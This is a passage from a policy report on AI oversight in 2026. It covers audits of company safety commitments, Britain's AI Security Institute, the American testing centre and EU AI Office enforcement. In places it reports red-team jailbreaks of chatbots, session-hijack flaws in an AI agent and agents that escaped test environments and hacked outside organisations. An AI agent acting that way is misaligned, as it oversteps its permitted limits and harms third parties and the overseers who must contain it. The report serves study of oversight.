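Lack of capacity is a weak explanation for missing company documents. Apple came last in the White House audit, and IBM had no full safety framework in December 2025, although Magic, a small start-up, had one. Lack of capacity is a better explanation in the case of government agencies, especially small ones. Agencies' own complaints about money and staff support this explanation, but an agency that wants a bigger budget has a reason to make them.

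The evidence for a lack of will is stronger in some cases, such as Meta's. *AI safety policies*, an earlier assessment by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, scored Meta at 48 percent against practices that the British government had recommended. Meta lost marks on securing model weights and preventing misuse, which reflected its choice to release models openly even though it had the skill to keep their weights secret.

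President Trump signed the 2020 order in December, after losing the election, and American agencies may have doubted that it would last. At least eight agencies published lists of their AI uses, or explained that they had none, after the Stanford researchers released their first findings in December 2022. They can't have gained much expertise in a few months, so embarrassment or pressure from above probably prompted them to act.

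The audits can't show how much difference penalties would have made, because they have no comparable group that faced them. The White House and Seoul promises carried no penalties, and agencies faced few consequences for missing a deadline. The EU's experience shows that a binding duty isn't enough by itself to ensure compliance, since two thirds of member states had not fully met theirs ten months after the deadline.

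### What public documents leave out

Nearly all of these audits rely on published evidence, so they miss some compliance. A company that protects its model weights well may reveal nothing about how, and information it shares with a government may be confidential. Agencies can also complete a task without announcing it. Lawrence and colleagues allowed for this by marking 26 requirements as unknown. Wang and colleagues gave items without public evidence a zero, so a company's score reflects both what it did and what it disclosed.

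Evasion is also hard to detect from published evidence, because companies write most of the documents themselves and have no reason to disclose a test they skipped or a safeguard they switched off. A policy can satisfy an auditor even if staff ignore it.

Suppose two companies each make 100 promises and keep 60. The first publishes good evidence for 40 of the promises it kept, but also has convincing documents for 12 that it broke. An auditor would score it at 52 percent, which is close to the true figure, but would misjudge 32 promises by counting 20 kept ones as failures and 12 broken ones as successes. The second company also has convincing documents for 12 broken promises, but it publishes evidence for 55 of those it kept. It scores 67 percent and seems much more reliable than the first only because it published more.

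To correct either error, an auditor would need to see internal records, talk to employees and repeat some of the tests. Reading more documents of the same kind will not be enough. GAO can do much of this work with federal agencies, but no public body had the job of doing it for the White House and Seoul commitments.

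## Case studies of government AI testing institutes

The audits of company promises relied mostly on documents that companies chose to publish. A government testing institute can examine the models themselves if developers give it access. Starting in 2023, Britain built one of the largest of these institutes almost from nothing, so its history is the main evidence on whether a government can acquire this capacity quickly.

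### How Britain built its institute

In June 2023, the British ministry responsible for technology had about 1,500 civil servants, one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. He had three years' experience and had interrupted his doctorate to take the job. That month the investor Ian Hogarth took charge of a new taskforce to evaluate the risks of the most capable models. After 11 weeks, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had over 50 years of relevant experience between them. In a second report seven weeks later, the taskforce gave the figure as 150 years.

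Headcount is a more useful measure than combined experience, which makes a team look stronger than it is because one veteran adds as much as several recent graduates. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. Ministers later renamed it the AI Security Institute, and by June 2026 it listed more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) counted roughly 100 employees in all, so the number who run tests may be lower.

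The institute hired from universities, intelligence agencies and AI companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Employees below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year. Many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join, and some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't plan to stay and that the institute will have to keep replacing them.

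Money is probably not the reason for the pay ceiling. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, gives the institute's annual budget as about £66 million. If 100 employees all earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the budget. The government could afford to pay them more, but it would then have to justify the difference to other civil servants.

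In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The effect on its annual budget depends on how long the money has to last; over three years, for example, it would add £40 million a year.

Testers also need computing power. The taskforce first worked with the prime minister's data science team to get it, and ministers later promised the institute priority access to a new national computing resource for AI research.

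Britain's taskforce had a working team within a year and roughly tripled it over the next two. It did this under the Treasury's ordinary spending controls, so its growth did not depend on special rules. But conditions were unusually good. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, backed the project personally after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the companies promised access to their models while the taskforce was still hiring. London also had plenty of AI researchers, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. A government without these advantages would probably take longer.

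### Steering research

The AI Security Institute influences outside research mainly through the Alignment Project, a fund it runs with other donors. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their operators intend. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects and said total funding had reached £27 million. If all of the money went to these projects, the average grant would be £450,000, enough to fund a small university team for a year or two.

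The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used) is little by the standards of the AI industry. If a company pays leading researchers $3 million a year each (an assumed figure), the fund would cover 12 of them for one year. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised a separate British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than seven times the Alignment Project's total, though the credits will cost the companies less than their face value.

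A fund of this size can't outspend companies, so it has to find questions they neglect and researchers who would otherwise work on something else. The list of grants doesn't show whether the fund has done so, because some of the 60 teams might have done the same work anyway. Researchers could test this by comparing what applicants studied after narrowly winning or narrowly missing a grant, but the first grants are too recent for such a comparison.

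There is better evidence that the institute has changed how others work. In 2024 it released Inspect, its free software for running model tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's evaluation tools. These non-profits do not have to write their own tools, though they may still study the same risks as before.

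The American centre also works through outside partners. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI published a test, DualChem, in October 2026 to help government agencies assess the risks of using AI models in chemistry. Scale also sells services to AI developers, so the centre needs its own chemists to judge whether the test is demanding enough.

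### Weaknesses that developers repaired

The British institute has a red team that tries to defeat models' safeguards. In spring 2026, the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes such results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. According to the New York Times, the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

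Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment tests. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) says that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed a "large number" of these vulnerabilities before release. Both accounts support the claim that testing leads to repairs, but neither says how severe the flaws were or how many the developers' own testers would soon have found anyway.

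OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that government testers can find flaws a developer has missed. However, the product was already on sale, so the fix did not come from a pre-deployment test.

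Repairing a safeguard may reduce risk much less than it seems to. If a safeguard has ten weaknesses and the developer fixes four, a patient attacker can still use one of the other six. The repairs help if they make the attacker's search longer, since many people will give up after an hour. A useful measure would be how long an expert needs to defeat the safeguards before and after a repair. Institutes could publish this without describing the method of attack.

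### What the cyber tests of 2026 found

The British institute evaluated the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, and of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later that year. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster.

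A test like this is expensive to build, but it measures something that short questions miss. Suppose a model has the same chance of succeeding at each step, the steps are independent and it cannot retry. The chance of completing the attack is then the chance of success at one step, multiplied by itself 32 times:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
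| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

An examiner who tested single steps would see the model's success rate rise modestly, from 90 to 99 percent, even though the model had gone from nearly always failing at the whole attack to usually succeeding. Real models can retry a failed step, so their figures would differ, but the example illustrates why a government needs people who can build realistic tests.

Interpreting the results takes expertise too. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the outcome, such as whether an AI agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake the agent had made along the way. Testers also have to check the agent's steps, and they have to keep making their tests harder. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

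It's harder to establish who acted on the findings. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it had already decided to withhold the model from the public because it feared the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. The institute published its results six days later, so they did not cause the decision unless the institute had given Anthropic similar findings privately beforehand. Security experts cited the results widely, which may have helped organisations prepare.

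The British government has since worked on its defences. According to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, two government pilots used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities, and a central monitoring service cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The autumn budget also provided £40 million for a unit that will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Several AI agents had hacked outside organisations over the summer, so ministers may have been responding more to those incidents than to the institute's tests. Even so, these measures show how testing could reduce risk without any change to the model. If a government learns early what the best models can do, defenders have time to repair their systems before attackers obtain similar models.

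### Effects on releases

In late 2024, Britain and the United States published their first joint pre-deployment tests, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The testers cautioned in both reports that they had limited time and resources. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That total has no breakdown by model and may include tests done after release.

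Developers' agreements with the American centre allow it to test in classified settings, and developers frequently give it models with reduced or disabled safeguards. Testers can then measure what a model can do separately from how well its safeguards prevent misuse. A model that refuses every dangerous request might lack the ability to help, or its safeguards might be stopping it. The difference matters if someone later finds a way around the safeguards. British testers don't receive information about how companies train their models, which makes unexpected results harder to explain.

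If developers repaired weaknesses before release, as Narayan says in the answer, testing changed some of the models that reached the public. There is much less evidence that testing changed release dates. Narayan names two developers but no model that either held back. The US administration did delay GPT-5.6, but it did so through political authority that no testing institute has.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, but developers decide whether to release them. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, the institute says its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model's safety. Developers told a House of Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee heard that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House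 of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Two companies could therefore receive the same test result and make opposite release decisions.

### The American centre and changes of government

The American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 under President Biden. It later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Although that administration dislikes regulation, the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, raising the number of developers with agreements from two to five. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, describes it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. One stated purpose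 of the agreements is to help the government understand international competition in AI.

The centre did worse on leadership and funding. A new director lasted only days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). According to the Associated Press, the centre has also lost other staff and receives $10 million a year. Even OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

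The centre has continued to produce technical work. In October 2026, it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents break the rules during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These include shutting down the unwanted behavior, confirming that it is contained and notifying the government. But the centre's role is uncertain. When leading AI companies joined a voluntary safety pact in September, President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will check what they do.

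In Britain, Sunak's Conservatives founded the institute, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 kept it but replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The original taskforce had given more weight to social harms and recruited a specialist in testing for them. In July 2026, a new prime minister moved the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported.

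Both countries turned their institutes towards national security and brought them closer to the head of government. But the British institute gained staff and money, while the American one lost staff and stopped publishing its assessments. A change of government therefore need not destroy capacity, although it will probably affect what officials use that capacity for. The British institute could still develop problems like the American one's, because its director is interim and the closer it sits to the prime minister, the easier it becomes for political advisers to influence what it publishes.

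### Joint tests in the international network

The British institute coordinates the international network of testing bodies. According to a British minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), the network had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science by March 2026. Its old name referred to AI safety institutes. The new name may help keep the network together, because members with different politics can agree more easily on how to measure a model than on what counts as safe. But it also commits them to less, because good measurements reduce risk only if someone acts on them.

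Members have published the methods and lessons of three joint exercises:

| Exercise | Models | Subject | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | Small differences in how institutes run the same test can change the scores |
| Early 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Safeguards against five kinds of harm in ten languages | Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, and people had to check the grades given by AI |
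| Mid-2025 | AI agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Testers need to examine an agent's steps as well as its final result |

The exercises mainly improved the members' methods. This is useful because a developer could otherwise use one government's results to dispute another's. If one institute allows a model a single attempt at a task and another allows ten, the same model may look harmless in the first report and dangerous in the second.

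The language exercise also drew on knowledge that the largest institutes lack. Kenya's members, for example, could judge answers in Kiswahili, which a British team would have to hire someone to do. Small members thus contribute usefully even if they have few engineers.

In a hypothetical example, building a test takes 1,000 person-days and running it takes 50, so an institute working alone needs 1,050. If ten institutes share the building equally, each needs only 170 person-days: 100 for building, 50 for running the test and 20 for coordination. For an institute with 20 testers, that is 8.5 working days per person instead of 52.5.

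Sharing also has drawbacks. A small institute that joins every exercise may have no time left to test the AI systems that its own country's hospitals or banks are using. If all ten members run the same flawed test, they will reach the same wrong answer, and their agreement will make the answer look more reliable than it is.

Joining the network also doesn't give a small member access to unreleased models. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so the members didn't need a developer's permission. Anthropic gave Mythos to the British institute for testing but to no other government body outside the United States. Most members gain expertise from the network, but not more access to the models they might worry about most.

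### Can an institute be independent of the companies it tests?

Critics object that an institute which needs a developer's permission cannot be a real check on it. The developer can choose which models to submit. If it releases ten models and withholds the two most dangerous from testing, it can truthfully say that government experts have tested 80 percent of its models. An institute that wants to see the next model may also hesitate to publish harsh findings about the last one.

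The British institute has publicly reported major gaps in every leading model it has tested, which is evidence against the idea that companies have captured it. It also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain companies and government agencies. Some of this secrecy is justified because a published account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. But outsiders can't tell whether the institute has withheld a particular result to protect the public or to spare a company embarrassment.

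Some industry support can be interpreted in two ways. OpenAI wants a stronger American centre, and the British industry group techUK had asked for the extra money that the institute received (techUK, *Budget Bytes*, 2026). Companies may value competent outside testers who find flaws before criminals do. They may also want a well-funded body that cannot give them orders rather than a regulator that can.

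Developers' respect for the institute was not enough to secure its early access to new models. A British minister had said in June 2026 that the institute had early access because developers respected it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. In September, however, Politico reported, citing anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had examined them. The institute said in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

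On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes this as testing resuming after an American block, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

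The episode shows unusually clearly that capacity is different from access. The British institute had about the same expertise before and after September, but for a time it apparently couldn't use it on at least one of the most important models. Britain recovered some access through talks with the US government and the companies. The American centre has a fraction of the British institute's budget, but it is in the country where most of the leading developers are based, an advantage the British institute can't offset by hiring more people.

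Legal powers are the obvious remedy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a statutory right to access models among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants a separate regulator that could require independent checks, pause dangerous training and block releases. The institute would supply technical evidence but wouldn't enforce the rules. Developers might speak more openly to testers who cannot punish them, but would be more guarded if the testers passed everything to the regulator.

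The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, complained that Narayan's October speech included no new regulatory powers or obligations on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Later that month, the government proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies, wherever they are based, and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

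Britain would still have trouble enforcing such a clause against an American company. It could ban a model from the British market until its testers had seen it, but the company might release the model elsewhere first. If the US government ordered the company to keep the model from foreign testers, the company would have to break one government's rules or stay out of Britain. The clause would work better if several large markets adopted it together, because a company would lose much more by staying out of all of them.

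## Case study of the European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Office can make a company open a model to inspection if the model is on sale in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. In law, most of the Office's powers belong to the European Commission, which uses them through the Office. But only a few dozen of the Office's staff deal with the most capable models. Britain's institute is close to the opposite case, with plenty of testers but no right to examine a model.

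### Powers over model providers

The European Commission normally starts by asking for information. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the AI Act, lets it demand the technical documents that providers must keep and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

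If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for a danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. *Article 92* of the Act requires the Office to first consult the AI Board, made up of member state representatives. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation with a formal alert, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry it out.

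The detailed rules on access date from 20 July 2026 and are broad. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can ask for a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company can't watch the tests.

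Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then require a provider to meet its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A provider of one of the most advanced models can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

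If the Commission sees an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and these can include keeping a model off the market. That may deter companies more than a fine, as with the oil tankers that ports detained.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can also see the documents behind the findings, although the Commission may black out business secrets.

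Mondaq describes powers to interview people and inspect company premises, but these apply to AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that built the underlying model. The articles on the models themselves contain no equivalent powers. Every power beyond the information request also requires specialised staff.

### How many people do the work

Published staffing figures for the Office range from 34 to 145, mainly because they count different things.

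| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | All staff, in six teams | Soares |
| 38 | AI safety team | Soares |
| 36 | Evaluation unit, probably the same team | Stan |
| 34 | Regulation and compliance team | Soares |
| About 35 | Staff enforcing the rules on models, as estimated by a SaferAI researcher | Soares, Dagens PS |
| 38 | Additional posts that the Commission has proposed | Soares |
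| Over 150 | Staff needed, as estimated by the same researcher | Dagens PS |

On 31 July 2026, the news agency AP reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office to begin monitoring AI companies. A day earlier, Soares had described the same posts as a proposal that depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so they would not provide extra staff when enforcement began on 2 August.

The estimate that the Office needs over 150 people comes from a researcher at SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for firm enforcement. Dagens PS calls the researcher Théophile Touzet, whereas Soares quotes Chloé Touzet, the organisation's policy lead. Dagens PS gives no method for the estimate, so it is an informed opinion, and nobody can check it without knowing which tasks it includes.

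The number of staff the Office needs depends heavily on what each check involves, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the Office wants to check 20 model releases a year and each employee works 44 weeks. If a check takes 75 person-weeks, the Office needs about 34 people, roughly what it has. If a check takes 330 person-weeks because evaluators design new tests and study the developer's security in person, it needs 150. That is not excessive for a body that must both test models and build legal cases, since Britain's institute lists more than 100 technical staff and has no rules to enforce.

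The size of the gap also depends on who counts as an enforcer. The safety and compliance teams together have 72 people, about twice Touzet's figure for current staff. Filling all 38 proposed posts would bring them to 110, still well short of 150.

The pay scales that Dagens PS blames for slow hiring apply across the EU's institutions, so the Office can't raise salaries on its own to compete with AI companies. New permanent posts also need funding in the EU's annual budget, which governments and the European Parliament have to agree on. Even if they approve the 38 posts, the Office has to find people willing to fill them. Britain's institute built a large team under its own pay ceiling, so low pay makes recruitment harder but not impossible.

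Outside experts can fill some of the gap. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and its scientific panel has 60 independent members, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model without a further selection procedure, but it must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. The rule guards against conflicts of interest, but it may exclude some of the best testers, whose main customers include AI companies.

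### How the Code of Practice turns duties into measures

The AI Act sets out in broad terms the duties of providers of the most advanced models, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025, spells out what these duties can mean in practice. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of such models, while a third, on safety and security, applies only to those whose models pose systemic risks. As Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance and does not replace the law.

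The table sets out the main safety duties, what a company does to meet them, and how the Office could check.

| Legal duty | Safety measure | Evidence from the company | Possible independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Tests that look for weaknesses and ways to misuse it | Test methods and results | Repeating the tests |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Safeguards suited to the model's abilities | Its own risk assessment | Review by outside experts |
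| Report serious incidents | Records of incidents and notice to the authorities | The report | Whistleblowers, victims and complaints |
| Secure the model | Protection against hacking and physical theft | Description of its security | Access to the hosting infrastructure |

The law requires providers to manage risks, but an AI agent that can use tools and act for hours without supervision raises different risks from a model that only answers questions. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk directs providers to passages of the safety chapter that cover a model's autonomy and its use as an agent. It calls its views on agents preliminary, so officials are still working out which measures the duty to manage risks requires for the kind of system that caused the summer's incidents.

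Most leading American and European developers signed the Code, but Elon Musk's company (which Soares calls X) signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has the same legal duties as the signatories but must show in another way that it meets them. These duties also apply to openly released models that pose a systemic risk.

Much of the system depends on what companies report about themselves, including which of their models fall under the strictest rules. According to the European Commission's published answers on the Act, providers must notify the Commission of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 calculations, and usually only the developer knows the exact number. The companies also choose most of the tests, run them and write up the results.

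*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter asking EU leaders to build the EU's capacity to verify claims such as figures for computing power and test results. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell support the letter. The Commission already has the legal power to request the records and repeat the tests, but it needs people who can find the errors.

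### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August, 22 days after they took effect, when it sent information requests to AI companies. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, both date the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirming that requests had gone out that week.

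These were simple requests, titled "Simple request for information" according to Mätzler. Mondaq explains that companies need not answer simple requests about AI systems, although the Commission can fine them for a misleading reply. But under the Act, providers of general-purpose models "shall supply" the information. According to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering. The companies therefore had a duty to reply in August but faced no immediate penalty for failing to do so.

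Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they follow up outsiders' safety recommendations. She said some providers had received no such questions because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, although some reports apply that figure to the safety questions. The number of companies that received safety questions isn't public.

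Virkkunen did not name OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients until October, when she said that several Chinese companies, which she did not name, were recipients too, according to *KI-Angriffe*, a report based on an interview with the German news agency dpa. By then the Commission was looking into OpenAI's and Anthropic's hacking incidents from that summer. The AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary explanations insufficient, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*.

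In November, Uuk's newsletter reported that the Commission had asked both companies for more detail. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* says that the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November. Sources differ on when the Commission sent the questions about the incidents, but two requests would be consistent with a general one in August and one about the incidents in the autumn.

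On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. No evaluation, corrective order or fine under the rules for general-purpose models was publicly known by that date. Opening proceedings would mean the Commission was considering a fine, but it could still close the case without one.

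### Experts, legal gaps and American pressure

Four months is a short time for a regulator to investigate a new kind of case, but the Commission has used only its mildest powers in a year of serious incidents. Observers offer three explanations for this, each implying a different remedy.

A shortage of experts would show up mainly in evaluations, which need people who can run and test a model. The lack of any known evaluation fits this explanation, as does the uneven pace of the work. By 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48, while by December it was reportedly ready to move against two. An office with few staff would have to choose its cases this way, but one with ample staff might also begin with the most serious incidents and read the companies' answers before testing their models. The shortage clearly exists, but its effect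 on the Commission's decisions is harder to establish.

The evidence of a gap in the law is firmer. SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* records that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer can therefore argue that an accident during testing falls outside the Act, however serious it is. On this reading, the Office also can't demand access to a model that a company is still developing. British testers get such access by agreement, although the Office has far stronger formal powers than they do.

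The Commission reads the exemption narrowly. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act begins to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. KultureGeek points to another argument, that Article 55 obliges providers to assess and reduce risks from developing their most advanced models. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

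Both arguments are plausible, but no court has ruled on them. Under the official's reading, the law applies only after a model has escaped, so the Commission could punish a developer for an unsafe test environment but could not inspect it beforehand. The argument from Article 55 would allow earlier action, at least against companies that already sell an advanced model.

The exemption may also be narrower than it seems. It applies to models before they reach the market, and Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was the company's flagship. If that model was already on sale in the EU, testing it again in-house would not obviously make it exempt. The attack also happened in July, when the duties on providers already existed but the Commission could not yet enforce them, so the companies may dispute whether it can fine them for conduct before August.

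Fear of American retaliation is the hardest explanation to test, because officials would be unlikely to admit it. They did have reason to be afraid. President Trump had threatened the EU over its fine on Google, and Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat AI enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. The Google fine counts against this explanation, because it shows the Commission was willing to penalise a large American company. But Trump made the threat after that decision, so it could have more influence on the next one.

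The American midterm elections in November offer a rough test of whether fear of Washington had held the Commission back. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the EU hoped that a weakened president would make a global AI agreement easier, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. If the Commission had been afraid, it might have become bolder afterwards, and the reported plan for formal proceedings fits this. But the companies' replies also arrived in late November, so the Commission might have planned proceedings without any change in American politics. Comparing how it treats similar breaches by American, Chinese and European companies would be a better test, once there are enough cases.

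No public evidence shows that the Commission dropped or delayed an AI case because of American pressure. The evidence for the legal gap is the most direct, because officials and outside lawyers openly disagree about it. More testers would not close the gap, but they would help the Commission prove what happened.

### Dialogue first, or penalties early

The Commission says it has the tools it needs. According to Arab 48, Virkkunen argues that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and can keep up with new developments. An official told Soares that the Office would seek "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Act allows the Office to hold a structured dialogue before it requests information, access or corrective measures.

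Starting with dialogue has practical advantages. The rules are new, and a company may have misunderstood them or may lack a reliable test for some risk. On the management view of compliance, guidance would help such a company more than a fine. Dialogue also saves staff time. If a company offers to fix a problem and the Commission makes the offer binding, the company can fix it long before a court would have upheld a contested fine.

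Good relations can also bring in information. Commission officials told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the summer's incidents before the public knew. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The officials are better placed to know, but they also had a reason to defend themselves.

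Dialogue had produced less before the Commission could enforce the rules. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an official said in March 2026 that larger providers were hesitant to share information, though some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The missing information included summaries of training data, which the law already required. Writing a summary takes little skill, so the larger providers seem more likely to have been weighing the penalties than to have been unable to comply.

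Just before August, SaferAI and other civil society groups asked the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a major accident. The later open letter goes further and asks for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. If the Commission opens proceedings in December or January, it will meet Touzet's timetable, but neither letter's signatories are likely to regard that as enough.

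Other critics worry about which risks get attention. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that the Office should not base its enforcement on headlines. She fears that cyberattacks and loss of control will take up all of its resources. Her warning conflicts with Touzet's advice mainly because the Office is small. With about 35 people, it can study a few developers closely or cover a broad range of risks, but it probably can't do both well.

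One way to measure what the new powers have achieved is to count how many large providers had published an adequate training-data summary before August 2026 and how many did so after receiving a request. The Office's staff changed little over those months, so a sharp rise would suggest that legal powers got companies to publish when dialogue alone had not. Such a count would be less useful for safety testing, where a published document is much weaker evidence.

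## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about public oversight

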